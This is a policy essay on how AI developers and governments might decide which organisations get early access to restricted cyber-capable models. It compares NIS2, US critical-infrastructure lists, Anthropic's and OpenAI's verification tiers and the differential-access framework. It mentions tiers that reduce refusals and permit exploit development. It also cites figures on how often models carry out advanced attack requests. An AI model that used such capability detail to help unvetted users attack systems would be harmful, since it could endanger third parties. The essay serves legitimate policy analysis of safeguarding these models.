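In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The sixteen sector councils remained but lost the legal arrangement that had let them advise the government privately as a group. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until the department restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). For more than a year, a developer would have had no official way to get a sector's collective view on who should get access first.

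The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Some news reports called it a proposal, but the notice that the department published on July 1, 2026 established it, for two years at first with the option of renewal. It keeps the sector councils and adds three new kinds:

- councils that deal with problems shared by several sectors;
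- councils for industries that don't fit neatly into one sector;
- regional councils.

The industry councils could give cloud providers and similar companies a more natural place in the framework.

The most important change for an eligibility list is how organisations join. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives, and membership could stagnate. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, says each sector's rules put up barriers to new members. Under ANCHOR-CI, sector agencies can recommend members, but CISA's director has the final say and can also remove them. A council seat would therefore reflect an official decision about a named organisation, which being in a sector does not. But CISA would be choosing advisers, and it has to include organisations of different sizes and locations.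 A small rural utility might get a seat because it represents many others like it, while a much larger one with a capable security team might not.

The rules for choosing members were also incomplete when the framework began. HSToday expected later bylaws to cover governance, membership lists and other matters that the July notice left out. FDD urged CISA to publish its eligibility requirements and explain its decisions. Sources disagree about legal protection. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's protections, and the exemption from open-meeting rules does carry over. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the new framework lacks the old one's liability protections, and representatives of Health-ISAC and WaterISAC raised this as a concern. Companies that fear legal trouble may tell the councils less about where their defences are weak, which a developer would want to know when deciding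 whom to help first.

The US instruments compare as follows if a developer or government wanted to use them as eligibility lists:

| Instrument | Does it name organisations? | Is it public? | Size | Right of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen sectors | No | The categories are public, but there is no roster | Most companies, by the National Law Review's reckoning | No official decision to challenge |
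| Prioritised asset list | No, it names assets | No | 1,404 assets in May 2021 | None publicly set out for operators |
| Section 9 list | Yes, through the infrastructure they own or operate | No, but owners and operators receive a confidential notice | No current public count | They can ask the department to reconsider |
| Systemically important entities | Yes | No | No current public count | None publicly set out |
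| CIRCIA covered entities (rule not final) | No, organisations identify themselves | The proposed test is public, but there is no roster | About 316,000, by CISA's estimate | No listing decision to challenge |
| ANCHOR-CI councils | Yes | Left to later bylaws | No fixed number | Left to later bylaws |

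## The case for using the legal categories

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 go part of the way towards using legal categories as eligibility lists. The European Commission announced guidance on access that would treat operators of critical infrastructure as one group of recipients among several. Vaibhav Garg, who works on cybersecurity research at the American internet provider Comcast, called for a public process but didn't specify who should get access.

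### The European Commission's Blueprint

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on July 7, the European Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to restrict their most capable models. But it objects that developers often don't make clear what criteria they apply or how organisations can get access, which may stop European authorities and infrastructure operators from using the models in time. That week, the EU agency ENISA was still waiting to test Anthropic's Mythos while Brussels negotiated the terms, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026).

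The Commission's answer is a "European Blueprint for structured access", a guidance document that it planned to produce with ENISA by the end of 2026. The Blueprint should contain:

- criteria for granting access to different types of organisation, and a way to identify those organisations;
- security conditions, so that access doesn't create undue risk;
- a mechanism to streamline access for "eligible entities", which would also give organisations early notice of developers' plans and let those with access share what they learn;
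- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

The action plan doesn't define "eligible entities". Its examples of who the criteria should cover are EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity providers and researchers. This list is broader than NIS2 in one respect, because a cybersecurity researcher may have no NIS2 status. But the final criteria could also be much narrower, depending on how the Blueprint defines operators of critical infrastructure. If it included everyone under NIS2, perhaps 160,000 organisations could apply. If it used the Critical Entities Resilience Directive instead, only organisations that governments had identified one by one would count. In late August, the European Commission's web page presenting the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*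 (2026), still described the Blueprint as yet to be developed.

The action plan does not require technology companies to allow access, so a developer could read the guidance and change nothing. ABC Color's report describes the criteria as conditions under which companies will have to do so, but the Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". The Record reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said no new legislation would accompany the plan.

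An AI developer would have one reason to follow the Blueprint. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, including cyber misuse, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce this with fines. The code of practice that helps developers comply mentions staged access as an example of a safety measure. The Commission wants the Blueprint to add further examples, so a developer that followed it could cite this when the Commission asked how it was managing the risk.

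The contingency measures respond to a recent loss of access. In mid-June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the order in early July after more than two weeks, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. A European hospital would have lost access during those weeks even if an EU guideline had named it as eligible. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "others will decide what we get" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). A European eligibility list can't do much about this dependence, because an American developer still needs its own government's permission to serve the organizations on the list.

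Two other parts of the action plan would need their own eligibility rules. One is a secure platform where infrastructure operators and public authorities could test AI on simulated systems. ENISA would decide who may use it, but participants would bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so the platform would be of little use to an operator that no developer had given access. The other is a campaign to match important open-source projects with sponsors, who could lend the maintainers skilled staff or AI models and tools. The European Commission lists operators of critical infrastructure as possible sponsors, so a bank with early access might help repair the encryption library it depends on, if the AI developer's terms allowed it.

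### Garg's call for a public process

Garg spoke at a panel discussion in Washington on June 3, 2026, the day after President Trump signed the executive order on trusted partners. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports his argument that private companies shouldn't make decisions about access alone, because those decisions affect the public. Without "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", he argued, companies might leave out organisations critical to infrastructure security. The panellists broadly agreed that AI companies' internal deliberations were not enough to decide who gets access.

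He compared the situation to the disclosure of vulnerabilities in the 1990s, when a researcher who found a flaw had few settled rules to follow. Publishing the flaw would alert attackers as well as users, while telling only the supplier risked years of inaction. Over time, researchers, suppliers and response teams developed the practice of coordinated disclosure. The comparison works well for process, since in both cases private decisions about who learns what, and when, can leave other people exposed. But coordinated disclosure has an obvious first recipient, the party that can fix the flaw, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of plausible first recipients, and the experience of the 1990s offers little help in choosing among them.

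Garg also did not argue for admitting everyone in a sector. He pointed out that an organisation has to run the model, check its findings, decide what to fix first and install patches at scale, and that many can't. His employer also has an interest in the outcome, because it is a large communications company that would benefit under most definitions of critical infrastructure. His argument is therefore best read as support for public criteria, which could include legal status among other things.

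### Public categories for a decision with public effects

Garg's point about the public interest leads to the most basic argument for the legal categories, which is that the public has a say in them. Suppose a developer gives early access to a software company but not to a regional water supplier. Some of the resulting risk falls on people who drink the water, who have no say in the developer's decision, may never hear of it and can't switch to another water company. The European Parliament and the member states, by contrast, decided in public that drinking water is a sector of high criticality. People who disagree with the categories can press for a change, and the amendments proposed in January 2026 show that the categories are open to revision.

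Another argument for the categories is that legislators and President Obama drew them up before anyone had a restricted AI model to hand out. Other interests may have influenced them, but they weren't choosing between Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's.

An organisation can normally challenge its NIS2 status with the national authority and then in court. The US section 9 list also allows for reconsideration. A developer that turns down an applicant need not offer either kind of review. But the legal remedy covers the classification, not access to the model. A court might rule that a company is an essential entity, and the developer could still refuse it unless the developer had promised to admit everyone in that class. The argument from appeal rights is weaker still for the sixteen US sectors, where there is no decision to appeal.

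Another argument rests on these organisations' legal duties. Article 21 of NIS2 requires essential and important entities to manage their cyber risks with measures that take account of the "state of the art", as well as cost. Under Article 20, their managers must approve and oversee those measures and can be held liable for failures. If a restricted model is the best available way to find weak points in a hospital's network, the hospital can reasonably complain that it is legally expected to keep up with current methods while a private company withholds one of them.

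Organisations with a legal duty to protect their systems need the means to do it. This seems to me a stronger reason to use the list than the fact that legislators wrote it. Legislators were deciding who should carry a burden, and they might not choose the same organisations to receive a tool that can also break into other people's systems. The argument from duty partly answers that concern. It supports giving a hospital the benefit of the model, though not necessarily direct access.

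### Duties that members already have

A developer that gives access to organisations it doesn't know worries about what they will do with the model and whether they can keep others from stealing that access. NIS2 already places some relevant obligations on the entities it covers. Article 21 requires them to address backups, staff training, supplier security and vulnerability handling, and to use multi-factor login where appropriate, which Anthropic also requires. After a significant incident, Article 23 gives an organisation 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within a month of that notification.

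National authorities also supervise the entities in these categories. They can inspect and audit essential entities and scan their systems without waiting for a problem, while they supervise important entities mainly after receiving evidence that something is wrong. For the most serious breaches by an essential entity, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulated hospital that neglects its security is already known to the authorities and has much more to lose than an anonymous applicant, who may lose an account for misusing a model.

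There is some evidence that the rules affect behaviour. InfoCom reports that in ENISA's 2026 assessment, organisations in critical sectors named regulatory compliance as their main reason for investing in cybersecurity. But the same assessment found serious gaps in IT service management, a sector that NIS2 covers. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% went a full year without any cybersecurity assessment.

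National scores alone would have misled a developer about organisations' security. Member states averaged 89.91 out of 100 for supply-chain practices among essential and important entities. But in the survey of organisations, 37% called supply-chain risk the hardest NIS2 requirement to implement, and outside banking more than a third felt mostly unprepared. Both results can be true, because the index measures national policy and practice while the survey asked organisations about themselves. NIS2 status proves that an organisation has a duty and a supervisor, but these results show that a developer shouldn't treat it as proof of good security.

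The supervisor could provide better proof. Help Net Security reports that ENISA wants member states to make operators of critical infrastructure attest to basic "zero trust" measures, meaning their systems check each user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Operators would also have to show during annual audits that they can respond to incidents. A developer could ask an applicant for the audit result, but it should still write its own reporting duty into the contract, because NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents to the authorities but does not require them to tell an AI company that someone has stolen their login.

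This argument is weaker in the United States. Federal regulators supervise the cybersecurity of banks and large electricity companies, but companies have no general security duty just because they belong to a critical-infrastructure sector, and the CIRCIA reporting rule is still pending. A shopping centre, for example, belongs to the commercial facilities sector but has no cybersecurity supervisor.

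### A rule that already exists

Speed matters because the advantage from early access will not last. ENISA (2026) estimated in July that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, or between April and July 2027. One industry representative told the agency that their organisation had gone from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used the newest AI tools. The organisation is unnamed, and its figures may be unusual. But if others see anything like this increase, a defender that gets access three months late will start a great deal of work later than it could have.

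A developer that wrote its own definition of critical infrastructure would have to settle many questions that legislators have already answered, such as whether a waste company counts and how to treat the subsidiary of a large group. Borrowing the NIS2 definition would save the developer that work. Registers could save more, because national authorities hold email addresses for the organisations on their lists and could tell all of them about a new programme on the day it opened. The developer can't see the register, so it would need the authority's cooperation.

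One rule could also serve several developers. At present, a hospital that wants restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI has to satisfy two companies with different forms and levels of access. Both need to know whether the applicant is a real hospital, who may act for it and which systems it runs. If both accepted a single confirmation of legal status, the hospital would have to prove that status only once. A shared confirmation would help smaller developers even more, because they may not have the staff to investigate thousands of applicants.

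But if every developer required NIS2 status, a water company just below the size threshold would be shut out by all of them. When developers use different criteria, an organisation that one overlooks can try another. Stakeholders told ENISA that small and medium-sized businesses might need help getting access to the latest models, and NIS2 leaves out most small businesses. Developers could avoid much of this problem by accepting legal status as enough to apply, but not requiring it.

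Finally, a legal category gives an operator a claim to early access that doesn't depend on being a developer's customer. Large technology companies already buy AI services and have contacts at the developers, while a municipal wastewater plant may have neither. Under an open rule, the plant can apply because of the service it provides to the town.

### Benefits that governments already tie to these categories

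Governments have used critical-infrastructure status to share out other scarce help, including priority telephone service, security testing and emergency support.

The American telephone schemes are the oldest of these. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives calls priority when the ordinary network is congested, and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) does the same for calls from mobile phones. Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) sets the order in which telecoms companies install or repair lines. CISA runs all three, and they are open to organisations with national security or emergency duties, including public authorities and companies in the critical infrastructure sectors.

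An organisation that wants GETS or WPS must show that it has a relevant function, not just that it belongs to a sector, and then nominate the people who need priority. For TSP, an organisation outside the federal government needs a federal agency to sponsor it, and each line receives one of five priority levels for repair. A power company might get a high priority for the line to its control room and none for the line to its billing office. The schemes therefore use sectors to identify likely applicants, but grant priority only to specific people or lines. An AI developer could similarly open applications to a whole sector but give access only to the staff who look for and fix vulnerabilities.

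The comparison with telephone priority fails because a mistake can do more harm with AI. If CISA gives priority to someone who doesn't need it, other callers may wait a little longer during a disaster, but if a developer gives a red-team model to the wrong person, that person may use it to attack a third party. Making a priority call also takes no special skill. A generous rule is therefore much safer for telephones than for cyber-capable models, and the success of the telephone schemes is weak evidence for how an AI developer should screen its users.

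The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 comes closer, because the help it provides is itself cybersecurity work. It funds coordinated preparedness testing for organisations in the sectors of high criticality listed in Annex I of NIS2. In these tests, professionals may try to break into an organisation's systems. The Commission selects the sectors after consulting ENISA and national representatives, and participation is voluntary.

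The Act also created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies that the EU contracts in advance to help with serious incidents. The incident has to affect organisations in the critical sectors, and a hospital under attack has to request help through its national crisis authority or response team. CERT-EU makes requests for EU institutions. Countries can convert services they don't need for emergencies into preventive work. The European Commission urges them to do this for vulnerability scanning, automated penetration testing (simulated break-ins by software) and advice on patching. It also suggests that the companies scan the open-source components that critical infrastructure depends on.

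If one of these companies had early access to a restricted model, it could use the model on behalf of many hospitals and send each one the findings. The developer would have to vet only the company. Legal status would determine who receives help, while those who handle the tools would be selected separately. That seems a more natural use of the categories than treating them as an eligibility list for direct access. Legislators wrote the categories to identify services whose failure would harm the public, which is a good reason to protect an organisation but a much weaker reason to trust its staff with an attack tool.

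NIS2 itself contains a third precedent, in Article 11(3). An essential or important entity can ask its national computer security incident response team to scan its systems for serious vulnerabilities. The team may also scan these entities' publicly reachable systems without a request, as long as the scan is non-intrusive and doesn't disrupt their services. The register of IP ranges shows the team which addresses to check. In its July paper, ENISA argued that scanning by national teams would become more relevant as AI increased the number of incidents.

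An external scan is much more limited than what an advanced model can do with a company's source code or inside its network. But the arrangement could reach many more organisations than direct access would. A developer could give a few dozen national teams access to the model, which they could then use to look for weak points at thousands of listed organisations, including those with no staff who could operate it.

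The teams would still have to choose whom to help first, and NIS2 lets them set priorities according to risk. A response team with a new model and a register of several thousand essential and important entities would face this choice immediately. ENISA raises a similar problem when it asks how authorities should rank incidents during a surge if all of them meet the legal threshold for reporting.

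## The case for choosing by reach, readiness and verified identity

A national response team choosing among thousands of listed organisations would want to know how many other people a fix at each one would protect, and whether anyone there could use the model. NIS2 doesn't require the registers to record either. Some proposals for early access therefore start with these two questions and pay little attention to legal status. Others start with who the applicants are, what they plan to do and how well they protect their accounts. Anthropic chose organisations for Project Glasswing mainly for their reach, while OpenAI built Trusted Access for Cyber around identity checks. By late 2026 each company had adopted some of the other's method.

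### Scoring defenders on criticality and maturity

Differential access is a framework from 2025 for giving defenders an advantage by controlling who gets cyber-capable AI. Its supporters argue that developers consider how criminals might misuse a capability but don't systematically check which defenders could use it safely. Withholding a model from everyone leaves defenders without it, while attackers can still use open models or steal a restricted one, and states can build their own.

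The riskier the model, the more tightly a developer would restrict access. It would offer low-risk models widely and encourage defenders to adopt them, and it would give riskier models to verified users in tiers. If a model could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, only a few carefully chosen defenders would get access. The developer would also set a specific goal, because "better cybersecurity" excludes almost nobody. If the goal is to remove flaws from open-source libraries, maintainers and researchers are the natural candidates, ahead of a power company's incident response team.

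The developer then scores each candidate on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, such as other people's software or the electricity supply. Evidence of it includes market share, the number of users and the harm to customers further down the supply chain if the organisation failed. Maturity is how safely and how soon the organisation could use the model. Security certificates, audit results, staff with AI skills and membership of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) all count towards it.

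The framework also sets baseline criteria. To get access to an advanced model, an organisation should have:

- at least moderately good security and no history of malicious behaviour;
- no record of major regulatory violations;
- a way to oversee how its staff use the model;
- a record of resolving security incidents.

The violations criterion slightly disadvantages regulated organisations, because a bank has a supervisor who looks for violations, while a small software company with no supervisor has a clean record by default.

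Organisations that score high on both measures are "keystone defenders". Examples include Microsoft, Apple, the Linux project, large cloud and security companies, and government cyber agencies. Helping them and keeping attackers out of them both protect many others. When attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a supplier of IT management software, the update reached about 18,000 organisations.

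"Low-maturity critical actors" provide a vital service but would struggle to use the model. Many energy and water operators are in this group because they run decades-old control systems and employ few people with AI skills. "Force multipliers", who include independent researchers, universities and people who report flaws for rewards, have the skill to find flaws in software that millions use, though few people depend on them directly. Supporters of differential access would put keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors first, and force multipliers after them.

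Under this order, a water company may rank near the top because it is critical but fail the baseline criteria because its security is poor. Supporters mostly resolve this by giving such operators priority for protection without giving them direct access to the model. The operators would get help through someone else, such as a company that already monitors their networks. For the most dangerous models, the developer or a government could keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks for operators that ask.

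### Three applicants on the grid

A large cloud provider scores high on both measures, so it is a keystone defender. NIS2 makes it an essential entity. In the United States, it doesn't fit neatly into one of the sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, although it is just as important to other organisations there.

A water company with 30 staff is harder to place. Supporters of differential access name water as a critical sector, which suggests that the company is a low-maturity critical actor. But it has few customers and nobody else runs its software, so a developer that scores it by itself could place it near the bottom, alongside ordinary small businesses. The US sectors include the company automatically, while NIS2 leaves it out unless its government adds it.

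An independent researcher with a good record of reporting flaws makes other defenders more effective. The legal categories do not cover this researcher, because they classify organisations and assets by the services they support.

| Applicant | Criticality | Maturity | Place in the framework | NIS2 | US sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | High | High | Keystone defender | Essential entity | No natural single sector |
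| Water company with 30 staff | High as part of its sector, low by itself | Low | Low-maturity critical actor, or low priority | Outside unless its government includes it | Water and wastewater |
| Independent researcher | Low | High | Force multiplier | Outside | No place as a researcher |

The framework also sets no scale for scoring applicants, so two careful developers could rank the same applicants differently. One diagram used to illustrate the framework multiplies maturity by criticality. In an invented example, a developer scores both from 1 to 5 and gives the water company 3 for criticality and 1 for maturity, and the researcher 1 and 4. The researcher wins by 4 points to 3, although the framework's stated order puts critical operators ahead of researchers. A hospital with 3,000 staff can read NIS2 and know that it is an essential entity, but it can't work out in advance how a developer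 will score it.

### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's choice of partners for Project Glasswing resembles the keystone part of this framework. The roughly 50 partners it announced on April 7, 2026 included the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and the network equipment maker Cisco, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. They also included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Most of these organisations make or maintain technology that a great many others use.

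Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows why reach matters. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an older Anthropic model. Everyone who installs the new version gets those fixes, whereas a hospital that spent the same effort on its own network would have protected only itself.

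On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and explained its choices in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some new members came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were suppliers or nonprofits that maintain code for other organisations. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

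That is a very high bar for an operator. No EU country has 100 million inhabitants, so even a national electricity grid would meet it only if the damage crossed borders. A supplier whose software runs in many countries can meet it much more easily. Anthropic gave the figure as a description of most partners, not as a minimum for all of them. It didn't explain how it made the estimates, so a rejected applicant would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had counted wrongly.

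Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The company didn't name the 150, but CyberScoop's sources identified two as Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company. A spokesperson said access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or that build or operate systems in core sectors, and that members could disclose their own participation (iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*).

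The results suggest members could put the model to use. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners supplied data (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). But these are the company's own figures, and nobody knows what a different 200 organisations would have found. The figures also count discoveries, while Anthropic says the hard part is now checking, reporting and patching the vulnerabilities.

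In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it never presented a group of 200 as enough. NIS2 and the proposed CIRCIA rule are on that larger scale. A company can estimate the damage from an attack on each of 200 applicants, but it would struggle to do so for 200,000 and would need simpler criteria.

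### OpenAI's checks on the applicant

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, as a framework based on identity and trust. Individuals went through an automated identity check, while companies requested access through an OpenAI representative. Researchers and teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI began expanding its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It promised to use "objective criteria and methods", including identity verification and bank-style know-your-customer checks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). It said it aimed to reach legitimate users of all sizes, including those who protect critical infrastructure and public services. An action plan from the same month argued against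 limiting such models to a few selected organisations, because attackers were already using AI (TechInformed).

An identity check can be quite objective, since a passport either belongs to the applicant or it doesn't, but other parts of the decision need judgement. One of OpenAI's factors is the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others, which is close to the idea of reach in differential access. Two reviewers could easily disagree about that ability.

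OpenAI was also more selective with its more permissive models. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It then opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports. The UK's AI Security Institute had just found that the underlying GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The models had similar ability, but OpenAI was giving thousands of verified people some form of reduced safeguards while Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to its best model. This difference came mostly from how each company judged the risk.

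In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Red adds models trained to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. Blue users can get more help with code review or malware analysis but still can't use the models for much of the work that attackers do.

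An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key to log in. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Red is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions, and Red users need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. In November 2026, OpenAI also limited reduced refusals on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, to Red. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore had to use those models with standard safeguards or switch to an older model.

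Supporters of differential access had predicted something like this. Force multipliers are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be among the first to lose access when a model's abilities jumped. OpenAI hasn't taken Blue away from researchers, but Blue becomes less useful to them each time a better model is released without it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started as a way to correct mistaken blocks. In April 2026, people could use a form called *Cyber Use Case* to ask for an adjustment if the company's filters had blocked their legitimate work. On October 6, Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing and gave it three tiers.

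| Tier | Who may apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws |
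| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

For the lowest tier, an individual shows a government photo ID, describes their security work and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more detailed evidence. A company with its own red team must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show that the testers are competent, for example through professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Staff also need background checks. A specialist testing firm can instead qualify with one outside credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international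 association of incident response teams.

This approach suits small applicants fairly well. The 30-person water company and the independent researcher can both apply for Defense Access without having to persuade Anthropic that 100 million people depend on them. But verification does little to settle who should go first when places or reviewers are scarce. If a thousand honest applicants pass, Anthropic still needs another criterion for choosing among them.

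The merger also left the top tier, Specialized Access, with uneven entry rules. Anthropic reserves it for teams that are authorised to attack very high-risk systems and can show that Red Team Access is too limited for them. Newcomers have to demonstrate that need, but existing Glasswing members move into the tier without a new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic chose many of these members in the spring because a flaw in their code could hurt a great many people. That is a good reason to let them search their own code, but it doesn't show that they need to test power grids.

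### Private criteria and paying customers

Critics see the same weakness in reach and verification. A private company sets and applies the criteria, and some of the applicants may be its customers. In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers".

The first lists of members give some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies and organisations that had signed up by April 16. Eight are banks or other financial companies, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and the other nine sell technology or security services. None is a hospital, water utility or power company. Five of the 17 are also among the early members of Anthropic's Glasswing that CyberScoop named. Three of those Glasswing members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run cloud platforms where customers can buy access to Claude.

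This doesn't prove favouritism. A failure at JPMorganChase or Microsoft would cause enormous harm, so an impartial official might well have put both near the top. Anthropic was also willing to help at least one AI rival, Google. To tell commercial favour from sound judgement, an outsider would need to know which comparable organisations applied and were refused, and why.

OpenAI replies that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. It has also given grants to smaller specialists, such as Trail of Bits, a security research company. In its April plan, it proposed that small operators that can't run a model themselves get access through security companies, sector bodies and programmes that CISA supports. This answers the charge that only large customers benefit, although it also gives OpenAI more sales channels.

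Part of Anthropic's reply is that outsiders benefit too. Its early agreements with Glasswing partners included confidentiality terms, which partners had wanted because they feared that attackers would target them. In May the company confirmed that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers or the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure (The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026)). This doesn't oblige them to share, though. A finding about a widely used router could help the water company if somebody passes it on, but no partner's scan of its own code will reveal a mistake in how the water company set up its network.

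The complaint about secret criteria was stronger in April than it is now, because Anthropic has since published the evidence it wants for each tier and its main reasons for turning organisations down. It considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are understandable, but an applicant can't resolve them by sending better documents. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, but the published procedure offers no appeal to an independent reviewer.

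OpenAI publishes its factors but not how much each one counts. To address part of the problem, supporters of differential access suggest letting an outside body approve users when the developer has a conflict of interest, such as when the applicant is a competitor. That body would still need criteria, but it would have less to gain from applying them unfairly.

### "Critical infrastructure" without a definition

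OpenAI and Anthropic already use terms similar to those in critical-infrastructure law. When OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity grants in February, it asked for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and "critical infrastructure systems". It later used the same term to describe who could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic lists critical infrastructure operators among the users of Defense Access, and describes Specialized Access as a tier for red teams that test "systemically important infrastructure". That phrase is close to "systemically important entities" in the US memorandum NSM-22, but Anthropic doesn't refer to the memorandum or any other legal definition.

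The undefined wording can help organisations that the law doesn't cover. A company that writes security software for power stations could fairly claim to be "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", even if no government classes it as an operator. But the wording leaves other applicants unsure whether they qualify. Anthropic's spokesperson listed the core sectors as power, water, healthcare, communications, financial services and national security. The list omits food, which both NIS2 and the US sectors include. A large food manufacturer could be critical infrastructure in both the EU and the US and still not know whether Anthropic would count it.

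Anthropic comes closest to using a legal category in the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. An operator of critical infrastructure can cite a "sector security obligation" as proof of its security programme, while another company might need a recognised certificate or a long-running bug bounty. A NIS2 entity has such an obligation under Article 21, so its legal status could replace an outside check of its security. That is generous, given how many regulated IT service providers told ENISA that they take over three months to apply critical patches.

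The same operator also needs a "sector registry listing", but Anthropic doesn't specify which registries it accepts. An American water utility has no sector roster to cite. An essential entity in the EU may be on a list that isn't public, while Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as a public registry. The European operator would probably have to ask its supervisory authority for a dated letter and upload that. Anthropic could name the registries and documents it will accept in each country so that neither applicant has to guess.

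## The case for governments naming the recipients

Anthropic doesn't know whether an American water utility is on CISA's confidential list of systemically important entities. If the US government chose who gets early access, it could use that list, along with intelligence it doesn't share with companies. In June 2026 it began making some of these choices, through a voluntary arrangement with developers and, for eighteen days, through export controls.

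### What officials can see

An intelligence agency may know things that a developer can't learn from an application or its own research, such as a foreign state's plan to attack a particular port or an applicant's hidden ties to that state. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. If officials were right, an identity check would probably have missed the problem, because the company was who it claimed to be. But outsiders can't tell whether the concern was justified without seeing the officials' evidence.

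Officials are also better placed than AI developers to see how sectors depend on each other. A hospital, a bank and a mobile network might all rely on one small power company, and a developer that assesses the four applications for access separately could easily rank the power company last. NSM-22 already directs CISA to look for such organisations, but the government's earlier attempts to list important assets went badly.

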